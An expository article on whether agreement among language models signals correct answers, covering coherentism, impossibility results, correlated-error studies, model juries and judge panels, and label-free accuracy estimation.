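Philosophers have debated the same problem with witnesses instead of models. Coherentism, a theory of knowledge, holds that our beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Coherence here means agreement or mutual support, which is more than the absence of a Dutch book. Olsson (2002) remarks in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a good novel may be more coherent than reality, so coherence cannot be enough by itself.

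Much of the modern debate goes back to a 1946 passage by the American philosopher C. I. Lewis. Lewis imagined unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Their agreement can make the story highly probable, even if each report is weak evidence and the story is improbable to begin with. A false witness could have told a great many other stories, so Lewis compared chance agreement to repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a large lot.

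Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime, and that each witness independently names the culprit 20% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. One report raises the probability that the named suspect did it from 10% to 20%. The probability rises to 36% if two witnesses name the same person, 87% if five do, and 99.7% if ten do, even though each witness is wrong 80% of the time.

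Lewis had insisted that each report must have some credibility of its own. In 1985, Laurence BonJour made the stronger claim that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required" as long as the witnesses are independent. If he was right, coherence could justify beliefs that had no credibility to begin with.

Michael Huemer in 1997 and Olsson in 2002 proved BonJour wrong within ordinary probability theory. A witness is equally likely to make a worthless report whether it is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so any number of worthless reports has a combined ratio of 1. In the example, if every witness picks one of the ten names at random, the named suspect's probability stays at 10% even if all ten witnesses agree.

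That result feels wrong, probably because anyone who saw ten supposed guessers name the same man would stop believing they were guessing. But if there was a chance from the start that the witnesses knew something, each report already had a little credibility, which is what Lewis required.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* covers several replies. William Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that a report be no more likely true than false, which doesn't make it worthless. With ten suspects, a witness who is right half the time does much better than chance, and two who agree are right 90% of the time. Huemer later rejected his own proof because he no longer accepted its definitions of independence and of a worthless report. Ted Poston argues that the refutation depends on the probabilistic framework and doesn't apply to theories that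 define coherence by how well beliefs explain one another. BonJour eventually gave up coherentism, but Haack (1997) notes that he still expected the correct view to contain "a major coherentist element".

Lewis's argument needs a strong link between agreement and truth. *Can we trust our memories?* by Olsson and Shogenji shows that this link depends on the Principle of Indifference, which treats all false stories as equally likely. The rise from 94% to 98% above relied on the same even spread of mistakes. If the police have already shown every witness a photograph of one suspect, the assumption fails, because false witnesses are then likely to name the same person.

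### Why no measure of coherence is enough

It is hard to say how much evidence coherence provides, even when witnesses are independent and partly reliable. Philosophers have proposed several measures of coherence. One divides the probability that all the reported claims are true by the probability that at least one is, which gives 1 whenever the witnesses say the same thing. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. With ten equally likely suspects, it gives 10 if two witnesses both say "Steve did it" and 3.3 if both say "Steve, Martin or David did it", because agreement on something specific is more striking. Ideally, on some such measure, a more coherent set of reports would always be more likely to be true, provided the witnesses are equally reliable.

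Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that this is not so. They compare two sets of three claims, each claim reported by a different source. These are the probabilities before anyone reports anything:

| | All three true | One false | Two false | All three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

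If each source is ten times as likely to report its claim when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability that all three claims are true rises to 61% for set A and 65% for set B. If each source is only twice as likely to do so, the figures are 17% for A and 15% for B. B does better with good sources because the main danger is then a single error, and A has more cases with one false claim. A does better with poor sources because two errors are then quite possible, and B has far more cases with two false claims. A coherence measure depends only on the claims, so it ranks A and B the same way however good the sources are, and for some sources that ranking will be wrong.

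Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, objects that a measure could avoid this problem by scoring the two sets equally. He proves a separate result for the simplest case, in which two independent witnesses make the same claim. Each witness is either fully reliable, with probability r (here not a correlation), or useless. A useless witness makes the claim with probability h, which is also the claim's probability beforehand. After both reports, the probability of the claim is

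(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

If r is 10%, agreement raises the probability of one claim from 10% to 33%, and of another from 40% to 52%. If r is 50%, the same claims rise to 93% and 89%, so the claim that started out less probable ends up more probable, again because useless witnesses seldom agree by luck on an improbable claim. Since the order depends on r, any measure that gives different scores to different cases of full agreement will sometimes give the higher score to the less probable claim. A measure that gives them all the same score avoids this, but it scores a claim with a 33% probability the same as one with a 93% probability.

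Critics mostly question what the comparison should hold fixed. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that Bovens and Hartmann's choice is not clearly appropriate and that other plausible choices avoid their result. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holding enough fixed makes coherence track truth by definition. Bovens and Hartmann would rather give up the assumption that any two sets can be compared for coherence. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one.

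Given these replies, coherence is still a useful rule of thumb. But converting an agreement score into a probability that the answers are true requires an estimate of how reliable the sources are.

### What independence requires in practice

Bovens and Hartmann call sources independent if each report depends only on whether the reported fact is true, not on other facts or reports. Sources that act in unison count as one source. Independent sources can make mistakes, and they can agree often because good sources agree whenever they are right.

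Models can also give different answers without being independent. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, stresses that a crowd of models benefits from weakly correlated errors, not from a spread of answers alone. If one model gives 60% and another 80% to events that almost never happen, their answers differ but both err in the same direction.

Models can share errors for several reasons. If a mistake appears on many web pages, models trained on those pages may all learn it, even if their designs differ. Models trained on different data may still use the same faulty method, such as ignoring the minus sign in a longitude, which Lin and colleagues saw in many models. Two systems that search the web may find the same outdated page. A user can also introduce a shared error by making the same misleading remark to both models, like the "gut feeling of around 70%" in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment.

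A second model should also not see the first one's answer, because that answer could sway it, as other agents' answers did in Xu and colleagues' experiment. If the models will discuss a question, a user can record their separate answers first and count only those as independent opinions.

Models with different names or makers don't necessarily make independent errors. Two products may run on the same underlying model, and one company may have trained its model on another's outputs. Gorbett and colleagues compared judgments of true and false claims derived from models' internal activations, and found that pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation only from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, a drop of that size would raise the chance that a shared judgment is correct from about 88% to 89%.

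Agreement with a less accurate second model can be stronger evidence if that model's errors are more independent of the first model's. Suppose the first model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If the second model is equally accurate but its errors correlate with the first model's at 0.4, an answer they agree on is right 87% of the time. If the second model's errors are independent, that figure is 90% when the second model is right 70% of the time, and 86% when it is right 60% of the time.

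For forecasts, independence also affects the best combined estimate. Suppose the usual chance of a recession in a given period is 15%, and two systems both answer 35%. If they relied on the same evidence, the best estimate is still 35%. But if each started from 15% and found separate evidence, say one in bond prices and the other in company hiring plans, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 3, and together they raise the probability to 62%. Someone who takes agreement on 35% as confirmation of 35% is therefore assuming that the systems used largely the same evidence.

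Questions about past events can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is, because models may have read the outcome during training. Douven asked 15 models 254 questions from a prediction market, some of which were resolved before the models' training ended. The large commercial models appeared to beat the small ones by 35.8%, but this advantage shrank to 8.9% on questions resolved after all the models' training data ended. Two models that have both read an election result will agree on it and be right, but that is little evidence that they will be right when they agree about the next election.

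## How often different models make the same mistake

Engineers relied on errors being independent long before language models existed. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the majority output is used. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

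Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. The individual programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the particular problem they had set. Some proponents of multiversion programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

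Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, so the method was mostly limited to safety-critical engineering. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have started experimenting with the method again. The reliability gained from extra versions still depends on how often they fail together.

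### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models' mistakes. It used published answers from two leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

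Two models with nothing in common will still give the same wrong answer more often than random picking predicts, because both will avoid an absurd option. If one of three wrong options is absurd and the models choose randomly between the other two, they match half the time instead of a third. But some pairs matched far more often than this could explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

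More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, the researchers estimated by regression that this happened about 60% of the time for two models of average accuracy and about 74% for two models one standard deviation above average. Having the same maker added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, higher accuracy added about 5 points, a shared maker 7 and a shared base architecture 8.

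Mistakes in the answer keys may partly explain why more accurate models make the same mistakes more often. A perfect model would be marked wrong only where the key is wrong, and two perfect models would give the same answer on every such question. Another possible reason is that stronger models get the easy questions right, so the questions they miss may more often have a plausible wrong option.

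Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 2025 with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities models assign to each option. They also found, as Kim and colleagues describe, that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Similarity also weakened oversight when a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one. In both cases, the overseeing model is least useful where it makes the same mistakes as the model it oversees.

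Ding compared the mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with those of three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. GPT-4.1 matched Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both missed, and Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. A baseline that accounted for each model's preference for certain option letters predicted matches on only 27% to 38% of these questions. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models had usually given these wrong answers consistently, so repeating the question would not have exposed them either.

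### Nine judges with about two votes

Developers often have a panel of models judge other models' outputs and take a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much such a panel benefits from its size. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

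The average error correlation between two judges was 0.391. To convert this into a number of votes, suppose that each judge's error has variance v. The average error of k independent judges then has variance v/k. If every pair of judges has correlation c, the variance of the average is larger:

(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)c).

The number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance is

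k / (1 + (k − 1)c).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Five judges already provide 1.95. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The judges' vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. They split between the two wrong labels on 22 of these pairs and all chose the same wrong label on the other 29. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs in total, and they were right on 290 of them (90.9%).

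These figures depend on what counts as an error. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that annotators disagreed on, so a judge could be marked wrong for agreeing with 45 people instead of the other 55. About half of the mistakes on the 51 pairs came from answering "contradiction" too often, which suggests that the models applied that label more readily than people do. A shared reading of the labels still counts as a shared error if the goal is to match human answers, but it may be weak evidence about shared errors in arithmetic.

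Kohli tried to separate such effects from plain difficulty by using the annotators' disagreement to measure how hard each pair was. This measure explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 14% with a finer division. But a pair that people find easy may still be hard for models, so shared difficulty could explain more. The result was similar on two other sets of sentences and on a task of choosing the better of two answers, where the panel had between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes. On both other sets of sentences, the best judge also beat the panel's vote.

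### When every model fails

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models in a larger group fail together. Suppose three models each answer half of the questions wrongly, and no two models' errors are correlated. All three might fail on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one failing on each of the rest. Or exactly two might fail on each of three quarters of the questions and none on the remaining quarter, so that all three never fail on the same question. In both cases, each model fails on half of the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter.

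Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine β, the rate at which all models are wrong on the same question, and measures it directly for 67 models from 21 providers. The models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A system that returns one of the models' answers can be right at most 1 − β of the time. This limit applies to majority votes and to routers, which are programs that choose a model to answer each question.

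All 67 models failed on 17 (5.2%) of the 330 MATH-500 problems that every model had attempted. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted a little over 2%. The count is small, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (3.0% to 8.1%) is above the prediction. All the models Chen tested also failed on the same 7.9% of programming problems and the same 12.7% of GPQA questions asked without the answer options.

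Models are more likely to all get a question wrong when they aren't given answer options. If all 67 models guessed at random on a four-option question, at least one would almost certainly be right, but a lucky guess is much less likely when a model has to write the answer itself. So if every model fails on only a few questions in a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses may be part of the reason.

The all-models-wrong rate also sets only an upper limit on the accuracy users can get by choosing a model for each question, and they may fall far short of it. With 15 models and 200 harder multiple-choice questions, the best single model scored 85.0%, and at least one model was right on 97.0%. The figures were 92.3% and 96.7% on an easier mix of tests, where Chen tried four routers, which choose a model for each question. None closed more than a small part of the gap, because the wording of a question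 did little to predict which model would get it right.

### A jury that outperformed trained verifiers

The best results for agreement come from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write twelve solutions to each problem. Four models from different families, including Qwen, then solved the problem once each without seeing the twelve solutions or each other's work. The method selected the solution whose final answer matched the one given by most of the four models.

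Liu compared this with models that developers had trained to recognise good solutions. Some of these verifiers, called process reward models, score every step, while others score the solution as a whole. All methods chose from the same twelve solutions:

| How the solution was chosen | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's most common answer | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
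| Larger step-by-step verifier | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| Best whole-solution verifier | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Jury of four models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Best possible choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

On MATH-500, the jury significantly outperformed both step-by-step verifiers that Liu tested, but its lead over the whole-solution verifier could be due to chance. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem changes a score by more than 3 percentage points.

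The jury may also have done well because its members were good at mathematics, whether or not their errors were independent. To separate these explanations, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated answers from single models of the same average accuracy. The mixed panels were 12 to 17 points more accurate on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference was between −1 and +4 points, which is compatible with no benefit. Repeated answers from one model were a better guide to which AIME 2024 answers to trust, although they were less often right.

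Liu counted no cases in 530 mathematics problems where all four jurors agreed on a wrong answer, compared with 6 in 198 GPQA science questions (3.0%). However, other figures in the same paper imply about two such cases on MATH-500, and the rate was 4.0% on OlympiadBench, a harder set of mainly mathematical problems. These figures weaken the contrast between mathematics and science.

Two of the six science cases were also marking errors, in which the jurors' answer was right but in a different format from the key. In a third, they gave the right quantity per mole, while the key gave it per gram. In a clearer shared mistake, all four models set up a particle accelerator problem in the same way and calculated 2,500 revolutions, when the correct answer was 3,536. Separate slips in arithmetic would be very unlikely to produce the same number.

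Marking errors may have affected the science and general-knowledge results more widely. Liu's jury scored about 46% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, but one juror, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85% alone on Chen's sample of the same test. If Liu's marking rejected many correct answers, the reported 14% rate of unanimous mistakes among the jurors is too high.

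The jury also worked on programs, using the same idea as N-version programming. Liu treated two programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs for a shared set of inputs. The programs passed 95% of separate tests when they all agreed and 53% when the jury split.

### One model's surprise at another's answer

A second model can help check an answer without writing one of its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) gave one model's answer to a second model and calculated the probability the second model assigned to each token. They measured the second model's surprise by averaging the negative logarithms of these probabilities and taking the exponential. If the answer is a single letter to which the second model assigned a probability of 80%, the surprise is 1/0.8, or 1.25. If it assigned 2%, the surprise is 50, which is a reason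 to check the answer again.

On MMLU, surprise separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (0.62 against 0.58). On trivia questions without a supporting passage, the first model's own uncertainty was slightly better (0.78 against 0.75).

Reading an answer takes much less computation than writing one. For users who can afford to have the second model answer too, comparing the two answers worked better, as these average AUROCs show for pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate:

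| Signal | MMLU | Trivia with passage | Trivia without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Whether the two answers match | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy over ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The 0.90 on GSM8K partly reflects how good the second model was. In some pairs, the second model solved 90% of the problems and the first solved fewer than 40%, so comparing their answers was almost like grading the first model against an answer key. On MMLU, a larger gap in ability did not make surprise more informative, and some of the best pairs were models of similar size from different families.

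The second model's surprise failed to identify the first model's errors when both had the same gaps in their knowledge. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. The study covered only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the second model was always at least as accurate as the first. It did not test whether a weaker model's surprise would help someone check a stronger one.

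### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may be somewhat inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, since a single wrong answer would count as full agreement.

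The majority vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, which averaged 74.6%. Someone without labels who picked a model at random would have done about 10 percentage points worse than the vote, on average. The paper concludes that majority voting does not help, but this is true for someone who already knows which model is best.

There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong. On two of them, the right option was "both" or "none", but the models chose a concrete answer. A third depended on a document the models were not given, and the last two were ambiguous or concerned a contested doctrine. Adding another model of the same kind would be unlikely to help on such questions.

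Models of similar ability tended to choose the same options, regardless of which company made the models. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But this comparison included correct answers, and two accurate models will often agree because both are right. It therefore doesn't show that Opus and Gemini made more similar mistakes than the two Claude models did.

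### Does mixing families help?

Several studies compared error correlations within and between families of models, which usually come from the same developer and share parts of their design or training:

| Study and test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, mathematics and science | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen, mix of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
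| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In every row, correlations are modestly lower between models from different families than between models from the same family. In Liu's study, repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.68, so most of the reduction came from switching to other models in the same family, and switching families added little.

Gorbett and colleagues examined whether the lower correlation leads to fewer shared mistakes. They paired 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. This gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. The figures in the table come from probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false using a model's activations. The researchers measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both probes accepted.

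With the first type of probe, false agreement was 9.8% within model families and 8.9% between them. With the second, it was 8.4% within and 8.9% between. Mixing families made no clear difference because, under the joint-error formula from the previous section, a lower correlation doesn't change the overlap expected by chance.

The researchers repeated the comparison with only the three families that had more than one model. With the first type of probe, the overlap due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while the overlap expected by chance rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. Total overlap therefore fell by about one percentage point, and this reduction disappeared when they compared only models of similar size.

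Using a slightly less accurate model can cancel most of the benefit of pairing models from different families. If two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the rate is 9.5%. Across individual pairs in the study, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing accurate models mattered much more than choosing different families.

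Reading activations instead of text did not make the models' errors more independent either. When the researchers adjusted the text answers so that both methods accepted equally many claims, false agreement was 13.3% for text and 9.1% for the first type of probe. The rate was lower for the probes because they made fewer errors. The error correlations were about the same, at 0.25 for text and 0.28 for the probes.

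### Agreement after a discussion

In many systems, models read each other's answers and revise their own before giving a final answer. This can improve the answer if one model points out a mistake that the others can verify, but the models may also adopt each other's answers without checking them.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight small models revise their answers. In 73,080 exchanges, each model gave the probability that a claim was true, saw another model's estimate and answered again. The claims included widely believed falsehoods, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory.

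If x is a model's first estimate, y the estimate it sees and x′ its revised estimate, the other model's influence is

(x′ − x)/(y − x).

A model that moves from 40% to 50% after seeing an estimate of 60% has an influence score of 0.5. The models sometimes moved past the estimate they saw, as in a change from 40% to 65%, which scores 1.25. At other times they moved away from it, which gives a negative score. If they had only averaged opinions, every score would have been between 0 and 1, and a connected group would have converged on a value within the range of its original estimates.

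If each round of discussion raises a group's average confidence in a claim by only one percentage point, the group will go from 30% to near certainty in 70 rounds, whether or not the claim is true. Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 models. The populations based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims. Changing the wording of the messages had a large effect, but changing which models could communicate with each other made almost no difference.

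The largest of the eight models had 9 billion parameters, so the study gives no estimate of how often today's leading systems would do this. Most practical systems also run for fewer rounds than such a simulation. But the mechanism does not depend on size. With any model that tends to raise its estimate after hearing from others, a group will approach certainty if the discussion lasts long enough.

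### Where agreement worked and where it failed

These studies used majority votes to choose answers and unanimity to judge which answers to trust. Voting improved little or not at all on the best single model for Colombian law and the sentence pairs, but unanimity was informative on both. All 15 models were right on 95 of the law questions, and all were wrong on five. Even if they all chose the same wrong option on each of those five, unanimous answers were still right 95% of the time.

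The table compares how often the panel's majority answer was right overall with how often it was right when the panel was unanimous. The last column shows how much unanimity multiplied the odds that the answer was right.

| Test | Models | All answers | Unanimous answers | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4 | 95.6% | 99.5% | 9 |
| GPQA | 4 | 36.9% | 76.9% | 6 |
| Sentence pairs | 9 | 72.0% | 90.9% | 4 |
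| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | at least 95% | at least 3.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 | 45.8% | 70.2% | 3 |

The figure for MATH-500 is based on only about two unanimous mistakes, and Liu's marking may have distorted the figures for GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The panels also differ in size. Still, unanimity was useful on every test, including those with many shared errors. Most of the difference between 99.5% on MATH-500 and 76.9% on GPQA comes from how often the panel was right to begin with.

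The number of possible answers probably explains some of the remaining differences, but not all of them. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, yet Liu found that about three quarters of the wrong answers to a typical question were the same option.

The kind of mistake also seems to matter. Many of the shared mistakes examined by hand came from a common convention or shortcut, such as using "contradiction" too readily, preferring a concrete option to "none", or setting up a physics problem in the standard way. Mathematics leaves less room for disagreement about conventions, but models can still share a wrong method, as the accelerator problem shows. None of the studies varied the subject, the answer format and the models' ability separately, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

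The question of whether a recession will begin by the end of 2028 is more like the legal questions than those in a mathematics competition, because it has only one possible wrong answer and the models may rely on the same news and rules of thumb.

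## Estimating errors from answers alone

The error rates and correlations in the previous section all came from questions with answer keys. Without a key, the answers of several models still contain some information about their mistakes. Researchers have used it to estimate each model's accuracy, detect when the models in a group cannot all be good enough, prove a minimum amount of shared error, and rank answers.

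### Accuracy from agreement rates

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the true answers, by comparing the observers with one another. The problem came from medicine, where the people who compile a patient's record make mistakes and the true details may never become available.

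The idea is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions. Suppose that model 1 is right with probability p₁ and model 2 with probability p₂, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which rearranges to

(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) = 2a₁₂ − 1.

The term 2p − 1 is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that is always right. If the two models agree on 74% of the questions, the right-hand side is 0.48. Accuracies of 90% and 80% fit, since 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, but so do 100% and 74%. Adding a third model helps, because three pairs give three equations for three unknown accuracies:

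| Pair | Agreement rate a | 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Models 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| Models 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two values that involve model 1 and dividing by the one that does not gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and model 1's accuracy, p₁, is 90%. The same steps give 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3, all without using any correct answers.

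However, 0.64 also has the square root −0.8, which leads to accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. If all three models reversed every answer, they would still agree on the same questions, so agreement rates cannot distinguish a good group from one that gives the opposite answers. The usual remedy is to assume that every model does better than chance, which is reasonable for most tests but not for a set of misleading questions. A few labelled answers would also be enough to decide between 90% and 10%.

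The calculation also needs many questions. With 100 questions, an agreement rate has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. If models 2 and 3 happened to agree on 57% of the questions instead of 62%, the formula would give model 1 an accuracy of 102%.

Dawid and Skene's more general method can handle more than two possible answers. It gives each observer a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can represent a doctor who often sees an illness that isn't there but rarely misses one. The method starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority's. It estimates each observer's error rates by counting how often they depart from this guess, then uses those rates to calculate a new probability for every possible answer. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

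Suppose the current accuracy estimates for three models are 90%, 80% and 70%, and yes and no are equally common. Model 1 answers yes and the other two answer no. The probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the truth is yes and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is no, so the chance that yes is correct is 49%. Model 1's higher estimated accuracy almost offsets the other two answers, whereas a majority vote would ignore that accuracy and choose no.

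### When the errors are not independent

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) tested the agreement-rate formula on NELL, a system that learns to sort noun phrases into categories such as rivers or fish. The test used three classifiers and 15 categories, with about 20,000 labelled phrases per category to check the results. Some of the estimated error rates were impossible values. On average, the estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points, which is a lot for this task because many of the true error rates were below 10%.

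NELL's designers tried to make the classifiers' errors independent by giving them different information, such as the adjectives or verbs near a phrase. The classifiers still made the same mistakes far more often than expected by chance.

Platanios and colleagues therefore allowed for dependence. Four classifiers have 11 agreement rates, one for each group of two or more. But they have 15 unknown error rates, one for each classifier and one for each group, which is how often all its members are wrong together. Infinitely many solutions fit the agreement rates, so the researchers chose the one in which the errors were closest to independent. On NELL, this lowered the average difference between estimated and true error rates to 0.5 percentage points and ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories.

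The method did less well on brain scans of people reading a *Harry Potter* book, where the classifiers had to tell which of two passages a person was reading. Its estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four. A follow-up with the same main title, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), adds logical constraints between categories, such as that nothing is both a fish and a bird, and reports better results than earlier methods.

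Choosing the most independent solution still relies on an assumption, and the resulting estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose three models are all wrong on the same 20% of yes-or-no questions, perhaps because of a common misconception, and each is independently right on 90% of the rest. Each model's true accuracy is 0.8 × 90% = 72%. Any two of them agree on all of the misleading questions and on 82% of the others, or 85.6% overall. Solving (2p − 1)² = 2 × 0.856 − 1 = 0.712 gives an estimated accuracy of 92% for each model.

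If the models had all been right on the misleading questions, they would have agreed just as often, and their accuracy would have been 20% + 72% = 92%. The formula in effect counts the shared errors as correct answers. The relaxed method gives the same 92%, because a solution with independent errors fits the three agreement rates exactly.

Milder overlap also distorts the estimate. The error correlations between language models in the previous section were often around 0.4 or higher. If three models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.4, each pair agrees on 81% of the questions. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 89%.

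Gorbett and colleagues saw this problem when they applied Dawid and Skene's method to their 15 open-weight models. Two models cannot share more mistakes than the better one makes, so their rate of false agreement should not exceed the lower of their two estimated error rates. For the models' text answers, measured false agreement exceeded this limit in 132 of 379 combinations of model pair and dataset, including 51 of 78 on film reviews. In each of those 132 combinations, the method had underestimated how many false claims at least one of the two models accepts.

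### Different error rates for true and false claims

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, call the agreement-rate formula incorrect for another reason. Models may err more often on false claims than on true ones. Suppose half of the claims are true, and three models are each right about 95% of the true claims and 65% of the false ones, with independent errors within each group. Each model's overall accuracy is 80%. Because all three do worse on false claims, their errors are correlated across the whole set. Any two of them agree on 72.5% of the claims, from which the formula estimates an accuracy of 84%.

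"Incorrect" seems too strong, because the algebra is right if errors are independent across true and false claims pooled together. But models that tend to say yes rarely meet this condition. Methods that allow separate error rates for true and false claims, such as Dawid and Skene's, avoid this particular bias.

Agreement rates also discard information, as *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out. Three models can give eight combinations of answers to a yes-or-no question, and the rate at which all three agree reduces the counts of these combinations to one number. If the models' errors are independent among true claims and among false claims, the full counts narrow the share of claims that are true, and each model's accuracy on true and false claims, to two mirror-image solutions.

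Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues see it as an advantage that the exact solution can reveal when its independence assumption fails. An accuracy on a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers, so an irrational result means the errors were not exactly independent. But chance alone will produce an irrational result on almost any real test. An impossible value is a better warning, but shared errors do not always produce one. For example, if true and false claims are equally common, and the three models with a misconception do equally well on both, an accuracy of 92% reproduces all eight expected counts.

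### Alarms that need no answer key

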